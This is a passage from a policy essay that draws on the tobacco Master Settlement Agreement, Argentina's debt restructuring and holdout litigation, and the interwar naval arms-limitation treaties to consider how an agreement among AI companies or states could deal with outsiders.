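The states that fail the test absorb the whole cut. If the cut is 17.83% of all payments, as in 2003, and those states are entitled to half of all payments, each loses about 36% of its payment. If together they are entitled to less than 17.83%, they lose their payments entirely. Maryland is entitled to about 2.26%, so it would have received nothing that year if it had been the only state to fail.

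A state therefore does worst when it neglects enforcement while most other states enforce the law. One question about Barrett's model was whether members would carry out a penalty that also hurts them. Here a state has to pay some auditors and lawyers to enforce the law, but it could lose a whole year's payment if it doesn't. Every settling state passed the model law, according to a bill report from the Washington State Legislature (2003). The participating companies had promised to support it, provided that nobody changed it or attached it to another bill. If a court struck the law down despite a state's best efforts to defend it, the state could lose no more than 65% of its payment.

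The agreement also bars participants from transferring a cigarette brand, formula or business for the US market to an outsider unless the buyer joins first, so they cannot avoid its obligations through a sale.

### What the outsiders did

In 1999 Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids thought it "highly unlikely" that outsiders would gain significant market share, because the large companies were so powerful and so many small ones had already joined. Four years later outsiders had more than 8% of the market. NAAG's figures show how the market changed:

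| Sales year | Original four | Later joiners | Outsiders | Potential payment cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 93.6% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 2003 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 17.8% |
| 2004 | 84.2% | 7.6% | 8.3% | 17.5% |
| 2005 | 84.2% | 9.7% | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| 2007 | 84.8% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| 2015 | 84.3% | 8.8% | 6.9% | 13.3% |
| 2021 | 78.7% | 11.1% | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| 2022 | 76.5% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 22.1% |

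Part of the early growth came from a mistake in the model law. The drafters included a refund so that no outsider would deposit more than it would have paid as a participant. But the deposit depended on a company's sales in one state, while the refund formula used that state's small share of what the company would have owed nationwide.

For example, a company selling only in Maryland might deposit $10 million there. If it had joined the settlement, it would have owed roughly $10 million to all the states together, and Maryland's 2.26% share would have been $226,000. The company could therefore get back about $9.8 million. A company that spread its sales across the country in proportion to the states' shares would get back almost nothing. Manufacturers outside the settlement responded by concentrating their sales in a few states, and some recovered virtually all of their deposits, according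 to an analysis by the Michigan Legislature (2003).

The amendment in the Washington State Legislature's *Certification of Enrollment* (2003) repaired the refund rule by changing the comparison, so that a company gets a refund only if its deposit exceeds what it would have paid as a participant on the cigarettes it sold in that state. Other states made similar changes, and Tobacco Law Blog reported after a 2013 arbitration ruling that only Missouri still had the old refund. Missouri was returning about $80 million a year, according to CSP Daily News' *Little Tobacco MSA Money Issue Missouri*. Its attorney general had told legislators that the law let small companies "game the system", but a coalition of small wholesalers and retailers repeatedly defeated attempts to repeal the refund.

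Outsiders' market share fell by 2.2 percentage points in 2005, while the share of later joiners rose by 2.1 points. This is consistent with the repairs pushing outsiders to join or reducing their sales, but the figures alone can't prove it. By 2021 outsiders had a larger share than before the repairs, even though the deposit requirement remained in force.

The growth of the manufacturers that did not join also deprived a public anti-smoking program of funding. From 2004, the original four participants had to pay $300 million a year for public education about tobacco only if all participants together held at least 99.05% of the market. The participants' share was below 92% in 2003 and has stayed well below the threshold since.

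### Ten years to decide one payment

The participating companies wanted their payments cut because they had lost sales in 2003. The auditor refused, since nobody had yet decided which states had enforced their laws diligently. Maryland went to court to keep the dispute out of arbitration and lost. As Judge Wright (2015) describes in *State v. Philip Morris, Inc*, a panel of three former federal judges began work in July 2010 and ruled that states had to prove their own diligence if anyone contested it. The companies contested the diligence of 35 states.

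The arbitrators considered eight factors, including how much of the escrow money a state collected, how many lawsuits it filed and whether it gathered reliable data, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Arbitration Panel Rules Against State of New Mexico* (2013). Missouri had the worst collection record. Manufacturers outside the settlement had made escrow deposits on only 102 million of the 432 million cigarettes they sold there, or 24%.

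In September 2013 the panel ruled for nine states and against six: Indiana, Kentucky, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Pennsylvania (Tobacco Law Blog, *Arbitration Panel Decides MSA Diligent Enforcement Disputes*, 2013). Maine, one of the winners, kept $44 million and expected about $5 million more (Maine Attorney General, *Maine prevails in nearly $50M case with Cigarette Manufacturers*, 2013). New York won even though it had not collected deposits on tribal sales, because the panel found that it had no duty to (Tobacco Law Blog, *Arbitration Panel Rules in Favor of New York State*, 2013). A state could therefore be found diligent even if manufacturers that had not joined the settlement sold some cigarettes there without paying deposits.

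Before the panel finished, 22 states had settled with the companies, which had contested 20 of them. The 22 states were entitled to about 46% of the payments. Maryland and others rejected the same offer. The original agreement had no rule for who should then bear the settling states' part of the cut.

The arbitrators removed 46% of the cut along with the 22 settling states and left the rest to any remaining states that failed the diligence test. Maryland and other states that had refused the offer argued that the contested states should count as non-diligent unless they proved otherwise, because they would then share the cut. For example, if the losing states were entitled to 15% of all payments, each would lose about 64% of its payment under the arbitrators' method, but about 29% if all 22 settling states counted as non-diligent.

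Maryland's appeals court rejected the arbitrators' method in 2015 but left in place their finding that Maryland had not been diligent. Maryland had signed the original agreement but not the later one, and the court would not let the later agreement increase Maryland's share of the reduction in payments. Pennsylvania won on the same point. The State of Missouri (2016) then argued to the state's supreme court that the arbitrators had amended the agreement without Missouri's consent.

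These disputes continue because the companies can claim a new cut in their payments for each year's sales. In September 2021, another panel again found that Iowa had been diligent, according to River Cities' Reader's *National Arbitration Panel Once Again Backs Iowa Tobacco Payment Dispute* (2021). NAAG's *OPM and SPM Maximum Potential NPM Adjustments* (2025) puts the maximum cut for 2024 sales at $1.69 billion. The amount the companies actually recover depends on the states' enforcement records and on settlements.

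### Better terms for one, better terms for all

Mississippi and Florida settled with the tobacco companies in 1997 and Texas in January 1998, and all three settlements had most-favored-nation clauses entitling the states to any better terms that a later state won. Minnesota held out through a trial of more than three months and settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to decide, for about $6 billion over 25 years. Because its terms were better, the companies had to raise their payments to the other three states by more than $4 billion in total. The clauses let those states settle early without ending up with worse terms than a state that waited.

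The companies accepted a narrower clause in the Master Settlement Agreement. If one of them settled a similar case with another state or local government on better overall terms before October 2000, the 46 states would get comparable terms. But the states would get no extra money if that settlement came after a trial had begun or after certain court rulings against the company. A deal like Minnesota's would therefore not have raised the companies' payments to the 46 states. From October 2000 the clause covered only public health measures.

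The agreement also entitles the original four companies to comparable terms in any state that settles with an outsider on better terms than theirs. This makes it expensive for a state to offer a holdout a special deal, since it would have to extend comparable terms to the companies that make most of the payments it receives. The standard terms for later joiners don't trigger this clause, and only the original four, acting unanimously, can waive it.

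### Did the settlement protect the large companies?

Manufacturers that did not join objected that they were paying for other companies' misconduct. *Tobacco's Two Tiers*, in Chief Marketer, quotes one as saying, "We didn't cause those damages, so we won't pay for them." On this view, the four companies accused of deceiving smokers had persuaded the states to raise competitors' costs. The exemption for early joiners strengthens this complaint, because a company founded in 2005 could never qualify, however well it behaved.

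The states also gained a financial stake in the companies' success. The Chicago Sun-Times' *Tobacco Settlement Has Failed to Clear the Air* (2003) reports that states had become so dependent on settlement payments and cigarette taxes that their finances were partly tied to the industry's. The New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke* describes how the city issued bonds backed by its share of the payments. When a customer switches to a brand whose manufacturer did not join the settlement, less money is available to repay those bonds.

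According to the model law, the deposit is needed because smoking takes years to make people ill. Without it, a company outside the settlement could sell cheap cigarettes, pay out the profits and have nothing left when the lawsuits came. The deposit ensures that there is money to collect if a court finds the company liable, and the company gets the deposit back if no one wins a claim. This reasoning answers the complaint about past misconduct, because a new company's cigarettes also cause disease. It does not explain why small companies that joined early deserved a permanent exemption.

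The original four manufacturers' market share fell from 93.6% in 1999 to 76.5% in 2022, which is evidence that the settlement did not keep competitors out. But the wholesale price increases suggest that the four could lose customers and still do well.

Outsiders and wholesalers took these complaints to court and mostly lost. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a wholesaler had alleged an antitrust violation, but held that the companies were immune because negotiating a settlement with the states counted as petitioning the government. In *Star Scientific v. Beales* (2002), another appeals court rejected a small manufacturer's constitutional challenge, holding in part that the settlement did not need Congress's consent as a compact between states because it took no power from the federal government.

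The challenge in *Freedom Holdings v. Cuomo* (2010) came closer to succeeding. Cigarette importers argued that New York's escrow laws supported a cartel. An appeals court let their antitrust claim proceed in 2004, but they lost after a trial and again on appeal because the laws did not require or authorize manufacturers to fix prices together. AI companies that settled together would have a better chance of defeating such a lawsuit if the government imposed the charge on outsiders and each company still set its own prices.

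### What an AI version would need

Suppose the leading AI companies settle with a group of states, agree to safety limits and pay the states $5 billion a year. The states require a deposit from every other AI company, and lose some of the $5 billion if they fail to collect these deposits. Such a deal could give governments a reason to pursue companies that did not join, even when enforcement is tedious or unpopular.

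A similar arrangement for AI would need a carefully drafted statute in every participating state. In the tobacco case, a single flawed refund clause let manufacturers that had not joined the settlement avoid most of the cost for years.

An AI agreement would also need a way to measure outsiders' market share. Governments already taxed cigarettes by the unit, so the auditor could count them from tax records. AI has no equivalent unit. Measuring revenue would leave out models that people download for free, and measuring usage would miss a powerful system that a company keeps for its own research.

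Finally, the states need a transaction to charge. A cigarette causes harm after someone buys it, so a charge at the point of sale applies before the harm occurs. An AI model can be dangerous before its developer has sold anything, and a developer abroad may never sell to customers in the participating states. A charge on chips or rented computing power would apply earlier, while the developer was preparing to train the model, but it would miss a developer that buys its chips outside the participating states.

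Even if the states could collect it, a deposit only makes staying out more expensive. Tobacco companies outside the settlement that made their deposits could still sell as many cigarettes as they liked, and could advertise on billboards if other laws allowed it. For AI, a deposit could help compensate people for ordinary accidents and misuse. But if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, members would need to stop the outsider from building it, because an account that pays damages afterwards would be of little use.

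## Argentina's bond restructuring and the creditors who refused it

The investors who refused Argentina's debt restructuring were holdouts, whereas most of the tobacco companies outside the 1998 settlement were free riders. The investors wanted more than other creditors had accepted, and they received it after more than a decade.

No bankruptcy court can impose a plan on a country's unwilling creditors, so a country that can't pay its debts has to persuade them to accept less. Argentina stopped paying in December 2001, during a depression that pushed half of its people below the poverty line. It defaulted on $81.3 billion of debt, according to *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"* (Cruces and Samples, 2016). More than half a million people and institutions owned the bonds, which came in 150 types governed by the laws of eight jurisdictions.

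### The offers of 2005 and 2010

According to the law firm Cadwalader's *US Second Circuit Requires Argentina to Pay Defaulted Sovereign Debt*, Argentina offered in 2005 to exchange the old bonds for new ones worth only 25 to 29 cents on the dollar. It warned that any bonds left out might stay in default indefinitely, and its congress passed a "Lock Law" that prohibited later settlements with their owners.

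Creditors had reason to hesitate before accepting the loss, because Argentina might later pay more to those who refused. Argentina therefore included a most-favored-nation promise called "rights upon future offers". The Republic of Argentina's *Registered Global Security*, which sets out the terms of one of the 2010 bonds, applies this promise to any better offer that Argentina "voluntarily" made for the remaining old bonds by December 31, 2014. Everyone who had accepted would then have 30 days to exchange their new bonds for the better deal. Each dollar of that new bond would count as about $2.97 of old debt, to reverse the reduction its owner had accepted.

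Even with this promise, owners of only 76% of the debt accepted. In 2010 Argentina suspended the Lock Law and made a similar offer for the remaining $18.3 billion. Anyone who accepted had to drop their lawsuits and release their claims, according to Argentina's prospectus. Total acceptance rose to about 93%, leaving about $6 billion of bonds unexchanged. Acceptance averaged 95% in 34 other restructurings, but Argentina had asked its creditors to take unusually large losses. Cruces and Samples put those losses at 73%, compared with an average of 37% for countries that restructured between 1978 and 2010.

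### How the holdouts won

NML Capital, an affiliate of Paul Singer's hedge fund Elliott Management, had bought old bonds cheaply and sued for their full value. It could win judgments fairly easily, but collecting the money was harder because the law protects most property of foreign states from seizure. In 2012 NML persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release.

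NML had more success with a clause in the old bonds, in which Argentina had promised that its payment obligations on them would rank "at least equally" with its other foreign debts, according to FindLaw's *2nd Circuit*. In October 2012 the federal appeals court in New York held that Argentina had broken this promise by favoring the new bonds. It upheld an injunction that barred Argentina from paying the new bonds without making comparable payments on the old ones (Justia's *NML Capital, Ltd. v. The Republic of Argentina*, 2012).

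"Comparable" meant the same percentage of what was due. If Argentina owed $500 million of interest on the new bonds and paid all of it, it would also have to pay the plaintiffs 100% of what it owed them. The plaintiffs' old bonds were in default, so their entire principal and unpaid interest had fallen due, about $1.33 billion in total. Argentina therefore couldn't make a routine interest payment to the creditors who had accepted the new bonds without paying these holdouts in full.

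Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Rules Against Argentina, Grants Stay for Certiorari Petition* points out that the court based its ruling on what it considered Argentina's extraordinary conduct and did not settle the meaning of every equal-ranking clause. When the court upheld the payment formula in August 2013, it noted that Argentina had promised to pay whoever owned a bond, even "a so-called 'vulture fund,' or a widow or an orphan".

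In June 2014 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina sent its bank the interest due on the new bonds, but the injunction prevented the bank from passing it on. In July Argentina defaulted again, on the bondholders who had accepted its offer.

### The promise that made settling dangerous

Argentina could have ended the default by settling with NML, but the future-offers clause had five months left. If a court found that Argentina had voluntarily given NML better terms, everyone who had accepted the restructuring could demand the same terms. According to MercoPress (2014), Argentina argued that these claims could exceed $120 billion. By that estimate, even a 2% chance of triggering the clause had an expected cost of $2.4 billion, more than the plaintiffs' entire claim.

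The word "voluntarily" might have let Argentina avoid triggering the clause, since a country that pays under a court order can say it had no choice. But that defense is stronger when a country pays a judgment in full than when it negotiates a discount, so the clause may have made the cheaper option riskier.

I don't think the clause explains the whole delay, though. Argentina had its own reasons to emphasize the risk. When the clause expired, there were still few signs that President Cristina Fernández would make a deal in an election year, according to LatinNews' *Economy foot dragging through 2015*. Argentina settled only after Mauricio Macri succeeded her in December 2015.

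In February 2016 Argentina agreed to pay NML and three other funds about $4.65 billion, roughly 75% of the value of their judgments with interest. After its congress approved the deal, Argentina sold new bonds to pay for it, and the judge lifted the injunctions in April.

Cruces and Samples calculated that the 2005 offer, including everything it had paid since, was worth about half as much as the claims of litigants who had won judgments in 2008. By that estimate, a fund that settled for 75% of its claim got about one and a half times what it would have had by accepting the offer. Funds that had bought at the bottom of the market profited far more. For the seven bonds with the highest refusal rates, claims with 2008 judgments had grown to an average of eight times what an investor would have paid for the bonds at that point. Settling at a discount reduced the actual return, but it was still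 very high.

The economists Guzman and Stiglitz (2016) called the settlement "terrible news for the rest of the world", especially for countries that face debt crises in the future. Creditors had seen that they could profit by refusing a restructuring. But the funds had spent years in court with no guarantee of collecting anything, and they were enforcing promises that Argentina had made in order to sell its bonds.

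### When a most-favored-nation clause helps

Spier (2003) explains in *The Use of Most-Favored-Nation Clauses in Settlement of Litigation* how such a clause can speed up settlement. A defendant faces many claimants and can't tell whose case is strong. Some claimants with weak cases would accept the first offer if they believed it was final. But they expect the defendant to raise it for whoever is left, so they wait, and the delay leaves both sides worse off.

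A most-favored-nation clause would extend any later increase in the offer to those who settled early. This makes raising the offer so expensive that the defendant doesn't do it, so nobody gains by waiting.

But the clause also sends to trial some claimants who would otherwise have accepted a higher offer later. In one of Spier's examples, the average award is 100, delay costs the two sides 10 per case, and a trial costs them another 40. Without the clause, 49% of claimants settle early, 42% settle late and 9% go to trial. With it, 83% settle early and 17% go to trial. The clause saves 4.2 per claimant in delay but adds about 4 in the cost of extra trials, so the net saving is small. If the claims are much closer to each other in value, the clause costs more than it saves.

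In Daughety and Reinganum's *Exploiting Future Settlements* (2004), claimants bargain one after another, and an early claimant can use a most-favored-nation clause to take money from a later one.

Suppose an early claimant settles for 40 with a most-favored-nation clause. A later claimant then sues the same defendant. A trial would cost each side 10, and for simplicity both know what the court would award. If the later claimant and the defendant settle for an amount S above 40, the defendant pays S to the later claimant and, under the clause, S − 40 to the early one.

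| Expected award to later claimant | Least the later claimant will take | Most the defendant will pay without the clause | Most the defendant will pay with the clause | Result with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 40 | Settlement, clause has no effect |
| 60 | 50 | 70 | 55 | Settlement, early claimant gets 10 to 15 more |
| 80 | 70 | 90 | 65 | Trial |

When the expected award is 60, a trial would cost the defendant 70. With the clause, a settlement of 55 also costs the defendant 70, because the early claimant receives 15. The later claimant will still accept 55, since a trial would leave only 50 after costs. If the later claimant is a tough bargainer who would have got 70 without the clause, the clause transfers 15 from the later claimant to the early one, and the defendant pays 70 either way.

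When the expected award is 80, the defendant can't offer more than 65, but the later claimant expects 70 from a trial. They go to court and waste 20 on costs, and the early claimant gets nothing extra. Without the clause, the defendant and the later claimant would both have accepted any settlement between 70 and 90.

In the full model, the defendant doesn't know how strong each case is. Daughety and Reinganum find that the clause can then reduce the total cost of trials, because it leads some later claimants to ask for less. It also gives the early claimant less reason to risk a trial by exaggerating, but a later claimant never gains from the clause.

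The more people have settled early, the more likely the clause is to block a deal. If 13 early claimants had settled for 40 each, the most the defendant would pay in the middle row would fall from 55 to about 42, and that case would go to trial too. Argentina's position was similar, since about $13 of debt had been exchanged for every dollar that had not.

Early settlers could waive the clause if it blocked a deal that would benefit everyone. But Spier notes that each has an incentive to refuse and wait for the extra payment, so early settlers can become holdouts too. In late July 2014, a group that reportedly held €5.2 billion of Argentina's new bonds said it had found many owners willing to waive the future-offers clause. Argentina defaulted days later without a waiver.

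These clauses usually cover settlements but not court judgments, so parties can disagree about whether a payment counts as a settlement. In 2000 the music service MP3.com settled copyright claims with four record labels for a reported $20 million each. Universal refused the same terms and obtained a $50 million judgment, although the two sides had negotiated the amount in the judge's chambers. The other labels argued unsuccessfully that this was a settlement. If they had won, MP3.com would have owed them another $120 million. Minnesota's tobacco deal did trigger the earlier states' clauses, because the state settled before the verdict.

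### Letting a supermajority decide

A collective action clause lets a supermajority of bondholders change the terms for everyone, so a few holdouts can't keep their old claims. The old bonds that NML owned required each owner's consent to a change in payment terms. The new bonds had collective action clauses, but these bound only the creditors who had already accepted the exchange.

Under the 2010 terms, owners of 75% of a series (a single bond issue) could change its payment terms. To change several series together, Argentina needed the consent of owners of 85% of the total and two-thirds of each series.

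When each bond series votes separately, an investor can block the vote in a small series by buying just over a quarter of it. Holdouts had only about 7% of Argentina's debt overall, but their share of the seven most affected bonds ranged from 20% to 82%. A rule requiring 75% approval in each series would have left some of these bonds outside the restructuring.

In August 2014, a month after the new default, the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published model clauses that many countries have since adopted. They let a country count votes across all its bond series together. If it offers every bondholder the same terms, 75% of the total vote binds everyone. If the terms differ, it needs two-thirds of the total and more than half of each series. A revised equal-ranking clause states that the country has no duty to pay its creditors in proportion, which removes the basis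 for an injunction like NML's.

Argentina defaulted again in 2020, when Guzman was its economy minister. Under the offer from the Republic of Argentina (2020), bondholders who accepted also voted to replace the bonds of those who didn't. Holders of about 93.5% of the debt accepted, and collective action clauses made their votes binding on enough of the others to bring the share replaced to about 99%. In 2010, nearly the same level of acceptance had left $6 billion in the hands of holdouts.

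Some creditors feared that Argentina would abuse the voting rules by waiting for the results, removing any series that had voted no, and binding the rest. Argentina's amended offer specified when it could regroup series this way. Supermajority voting weakens holdouts, but minority creditors then need protection from a debtor that can choose whose votes count.

### Why a vote can bind a bondholder but not an outsider

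Collective action clauses are consistent with the rule that a contract binds only those who agree to it. Anyone who buys the bond, even years after it was issued, accepts its voting rule and is therefore bound by the result of a vote they lose. A state that never joined an AI treaty has not agreed to be outvoted, and neither has a company that signed nothing. States could accept majority voting when they join a treaty, but the votes would bind only members.

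A bond's voting rule is also harder to escape than an AI treaty. A bondholder can sell, but the same clause then binds the buyer, whereas a state that withdraws from a treaty keeps its chips and researchers, which the treaty no longer covers.

Bond restructurings are also easier to enforce than limits on AI development. After a successful vote, a holdout has a smaller claim, and a court can refuse to award more. An AI limit requires a developer to stop doing something, so someone has to detect a violation and act on it.

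The closest equivalent for AI would attach a voting rule to something developers need. For example, a chip maker could sell only to companies that agree to follow safety limits adopted by a supermajority of its customers, and to impose the same condition on anyone they resell the chips to. This would work only while developers had no comparable supplier. It also would not cover chips already sold without the condition, just as Argentina's new clauses did not cover its old bonds.

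## Naval arms limits of 1922 to 1938 and the navies outside them

Unlike bondholders with collective action clauses, the naval powers of the 1920s and 1930s could not outvote a country that stayed out. Their later treaties instead let members exceed the limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them. This provision, which became known as the escalator clause, is an early example of a competitor clause, like those in some AI companies' safety policies.

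### Who was in and who was out

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at enormous cost. In Washington in February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit their fleets. The treaty (FCDO, 1924) capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, mainly battleships. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a caliber (inner barrel width) above 16 inches.

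Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to cut theirs too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

The Washington treaty did not cap the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to caps on all three in London in 1930, in Part III of a new treaty. France and Italy signed other parts of it but stayed out of Part III, so Britain was bound by cruiser limits that did not apply to these two nearby navies.

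Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and its obligations ended two years later. It walked out of the next London conference on January 15, 1936. Only the United States, France, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed the resulting treaty that March. Italy stayed out until December 1938. Britain extended similar limits to Germany and the Soviet Union through separate agreements in 1937.

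The 1936 treaty limited the size of each ship and its guns but no longer capped whole fleets. Norman Davis, who had led the US delegation, called the absence of Japan and Italy "regrettable but unavoidable" in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936).

### How the escalator clause worked

The first version was Article 21 of the 1930 treaty, which appears in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. A party to Part III could exceed its tonnage limits if, in its own judgment, an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. It could do so after telling the other two parties how much extra tonnage it needed and why. The others could then increase the same category in proportion. If Britain added 20% to its destroyer tonnage in response to French destroyers, Japan could add 20% too, even though the French ships posed little threat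 to Japan.

In May 1936 Britain gave notice that it would exceed the limits, and the United States did not plan to object, according to *Britain to Exceed Treaty Limits*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

The 1936 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, had a separate rule for battleship guns and a more demanding escalator clause, Article 25:

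| Provision | What triggered it | Delay | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | A party's opinion that an outsider's building affected its security | None | Whatever increase the party specified |
| 1936, Article 4 (guns) | Any Washington power failing to accept 14-inch guns by April 1, 1937 | None | 16 inches |
| 1936, Article 25 | An outsider authorizing, building or acquiring a ship beyond the limits | Three months | None, unless the parties agreed on one |

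To use Article 25, a party had to notify the others, stating exactly how it planned to exceed the limits and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the excess to a minimum. Unless they agreed otherwise, three months after the first notice any party, including one that had not given notice, could exceed the limits "if, and to the extent to which, he considers such departures necessary" for national security. No court or inspector checked the claim about the outsider, and no other party could veto the departure.

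### Larger guns

Early in 1937 Britain planned to tell Japan that the other naval powers had accepted the 14-inch gun limit and that Japan must decide whether to be the only one opposed, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan refused the limit on March 27, and it returned to 16 inches.

Britain had pressed for smaller guns, largely to save money, and Japan's delay in answering hurt it most. The historian Matthew Wright explains on the website Navy General Board that Britain had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before Japan answered. All five ships of its King George V class therefore got 14-inch guns. The United States' later schedule let it switch its North Carolina class to 16-inch guns.

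### Invoking the clause without proof

Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament on February 7, 1938, that Britain had received "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building, or planning to build, ships beyond the treaty limits (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8*, 1938). On February 5, Britain, France and the United States had asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were false. Without these assurances, they would resume their freedom to build.

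Japan refused a week later. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, it argued that a country with a weaker navy needs secrecy. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reports that US officials took the refusal as a challenge to a "blue sky" building race.

The reports were correct, but the three governments could not prove it. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. A French diplomat told the British and Americans that his government had not been able to confirm the reports with certainty either.

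According to *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, Davis thought the United States could not certify what Article 25 required. He preferred Article 26, which covered other changes in circumstances but only let a party change its building program for the current year. The US Navy wanted Article 25, which could lift the limits on ship size until the treaty expired in 1942.

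Hull still thought Article 26 was legally safer, but he agreed to use Article 25. To get around the lack of proof, he suggested in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* that the parties say Japan's refusal left them "no alternative" but to accept the reports. This made the clause usable, but it also meant that secrecy alone could trigger it. The other governments could have made the same argument if Japan had been building 35,000-ton ships and refusing to discuss them.

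Japan's ambassador in London had privately asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* records the British answer. Japan would have to state that it had not built, was not building and did not currently intend to build ships beyond the limits. It would also have to give its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn of any change. Britain would not need to publish the figures, and saw no objection to giving Japan similar information in return. Japan could not have given these assurances truthfully, because it had already started building the battleship *Yamato*. In late May, *Britain's Reply*, on Papers Past, reported that Britain had sought a gesture from Tokyo for six weeks without success.

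### What Japan was building

Japanese designers had been working on the new battleships since 1934. They settled the design in March 1937, the same month that Japan rejected the 14-inch limit. Each ship would displace 64,000 tons and carry nine 18.1-inch guns. Japan laid down *Yamato* in November 1937 and its sister ship, *Musashi*, on March 29, 1938. Japan broke no naval treaty by building them, since its obligations on ship size had ended in 1936.

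An essay on NavWeaps, drawing on work by the historian John Prados, traces what foreign observers believed about these ships:

| Date | Observer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | US naval attaché in Tokyo | Designs for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons |
| January 1938 | The next US attaché | Two ships under construction, well over 35,000 tons, with 16-inch guns |
| Before the Pacific War | British, French and German attachés | 45,000 tons |
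| Before the Pacific War | Soviet attaché | Barely over 35,000 tons |
| October 1942 | US naval intelligence | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns |
| February 1944 | US analysts, using aerial photographs | At least 60,000 tons, 18-inch guns |

The attachés were right that Japan was exceeding the old limit, which was all that Article 25 required. But their estimates would have badly misled a government choosing a new limit. Japan encouraged the mistake by calling the guns "special type 40 cm", which is about 16 inches. As late as August 1944, a US naval intelligence publication listed *Yamato* at 40,000 tons.

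The 1936 London Naval Treaty required its members to give one another each ship's dimensions, speed and armament at least four months before laying its keel. Japan hadn't signed, so the United States had detailed information about planned British battleships but had to guess at the Japanese ones.

### The 45,000-ton limit

Britain and the United States gave notice under Article 25 at the end of March 1938. France did not, and said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that size, according to Papers Past's *Naval Force*.

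The United States initially wanted no new limit on ship size or guns. Hull warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that on April 12 the British argued that even a high limit was better than none. The French feared that without a limit, other European navies would build larger ships. Britain also had to tell Germany and the Soviet Union what it planned to build.

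Britain wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons. Wright explains that a 45,000-ton ship meeting British requirements would have been too wide for British naval docks. In May Hull offered a choice between no limit and a limit of 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. He added that the United States had agreed to set a limit largely because of the British arguments.

The three countries signed a protocol on June 30 that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the guns at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but was the lowest figure the three could agree on, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Britain would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and the Soviet Union followed on July 6. The new limit was still 19,000 tons below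 *Yamato*'s design.

### Did the clause preserve the treaty or undo it?

After Japan's refusal, the remaining parties still had a common limit and exchanged building plans. Without Article 25, they would have had to keep building 35,000-ton ships or break a treaty that ran until the end of 1942. The compulsory consultation seems to have helped, since the United States entered the talks wanting no limit and accepted one. Article 25 may also have made the treaty possible. Britain's top admiral, Lord Chatfield, said in the April talks that the American delegation had supplied the article's wording.

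But the new limit barely restrained the parties. The United States, the most demanding member, had refused to go below 45,000 tons, and this effectively set the limit for everyone. According to Wright, the first US sketches for a faster battleship started at just over 49,000 tons, so the limit may have reduced American plans by about 8%. Britain's docks constrained it more than the protocol did. War broke out in Europe 14 months later, and the treaty let countries at war suspend their obligations.

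A harsher view is that the treaty's own terms provided for its collapse. Japan's first refusal automatically raised the limit on gun size. Its second refusal gave the parties grounds to abandon the limit on ship size, and the treaty set no higher limit to replace it. One member's decision to escalate also freed the others from the limit, which is why France worried about the effect on Europe.

The 1936 treaty made its limits easy to abandon, but Article 25 did not cause Japan to leave or to build *Yamato*. Japan had given notice more than a year before the treaty existed, and it completed the ship's design a year before anyone invoked the article.

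The clause also failed to deter Japan. Unlike some penalties in Barrett's model, the members' threat to build larger ships was believable, because the US Navy wanted such ships anyway. But Japan's industry could not build as many ships as America's, so Japan wanted each ship to be more powerful. Its navy minister had told a secret session of parliament that building without treaty limits would bring "an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality", according to the US attaché's 1936 report.

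The gun limit held up better than the limit on ship size. The drafters had chosen 16 inches in advance as the fallback, and the parties kept to it in 1938 even though Hull had first asked for complete freedom. Britain and the United States already had battleships with 16-inch guns, which helped. The treaty had no fallback for ship size, so the parties had to negotiate one while Japan was building.

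## The ozone and climate treaties

The 1936 naval treaty let its members build larger ships if an outsider did. The countries that negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 instead used trade bans to discourage others from staying out, and in 1990 they offered poorer countries money to join. Every country has since joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had no trade bans and offered poorer countries much less money. The United States never ratified it, and Canada left.

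The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so each country's cuts protect everyone, including countries that make no cuts, as in Barrett's coalition model.

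### Rules for joining and for staying out

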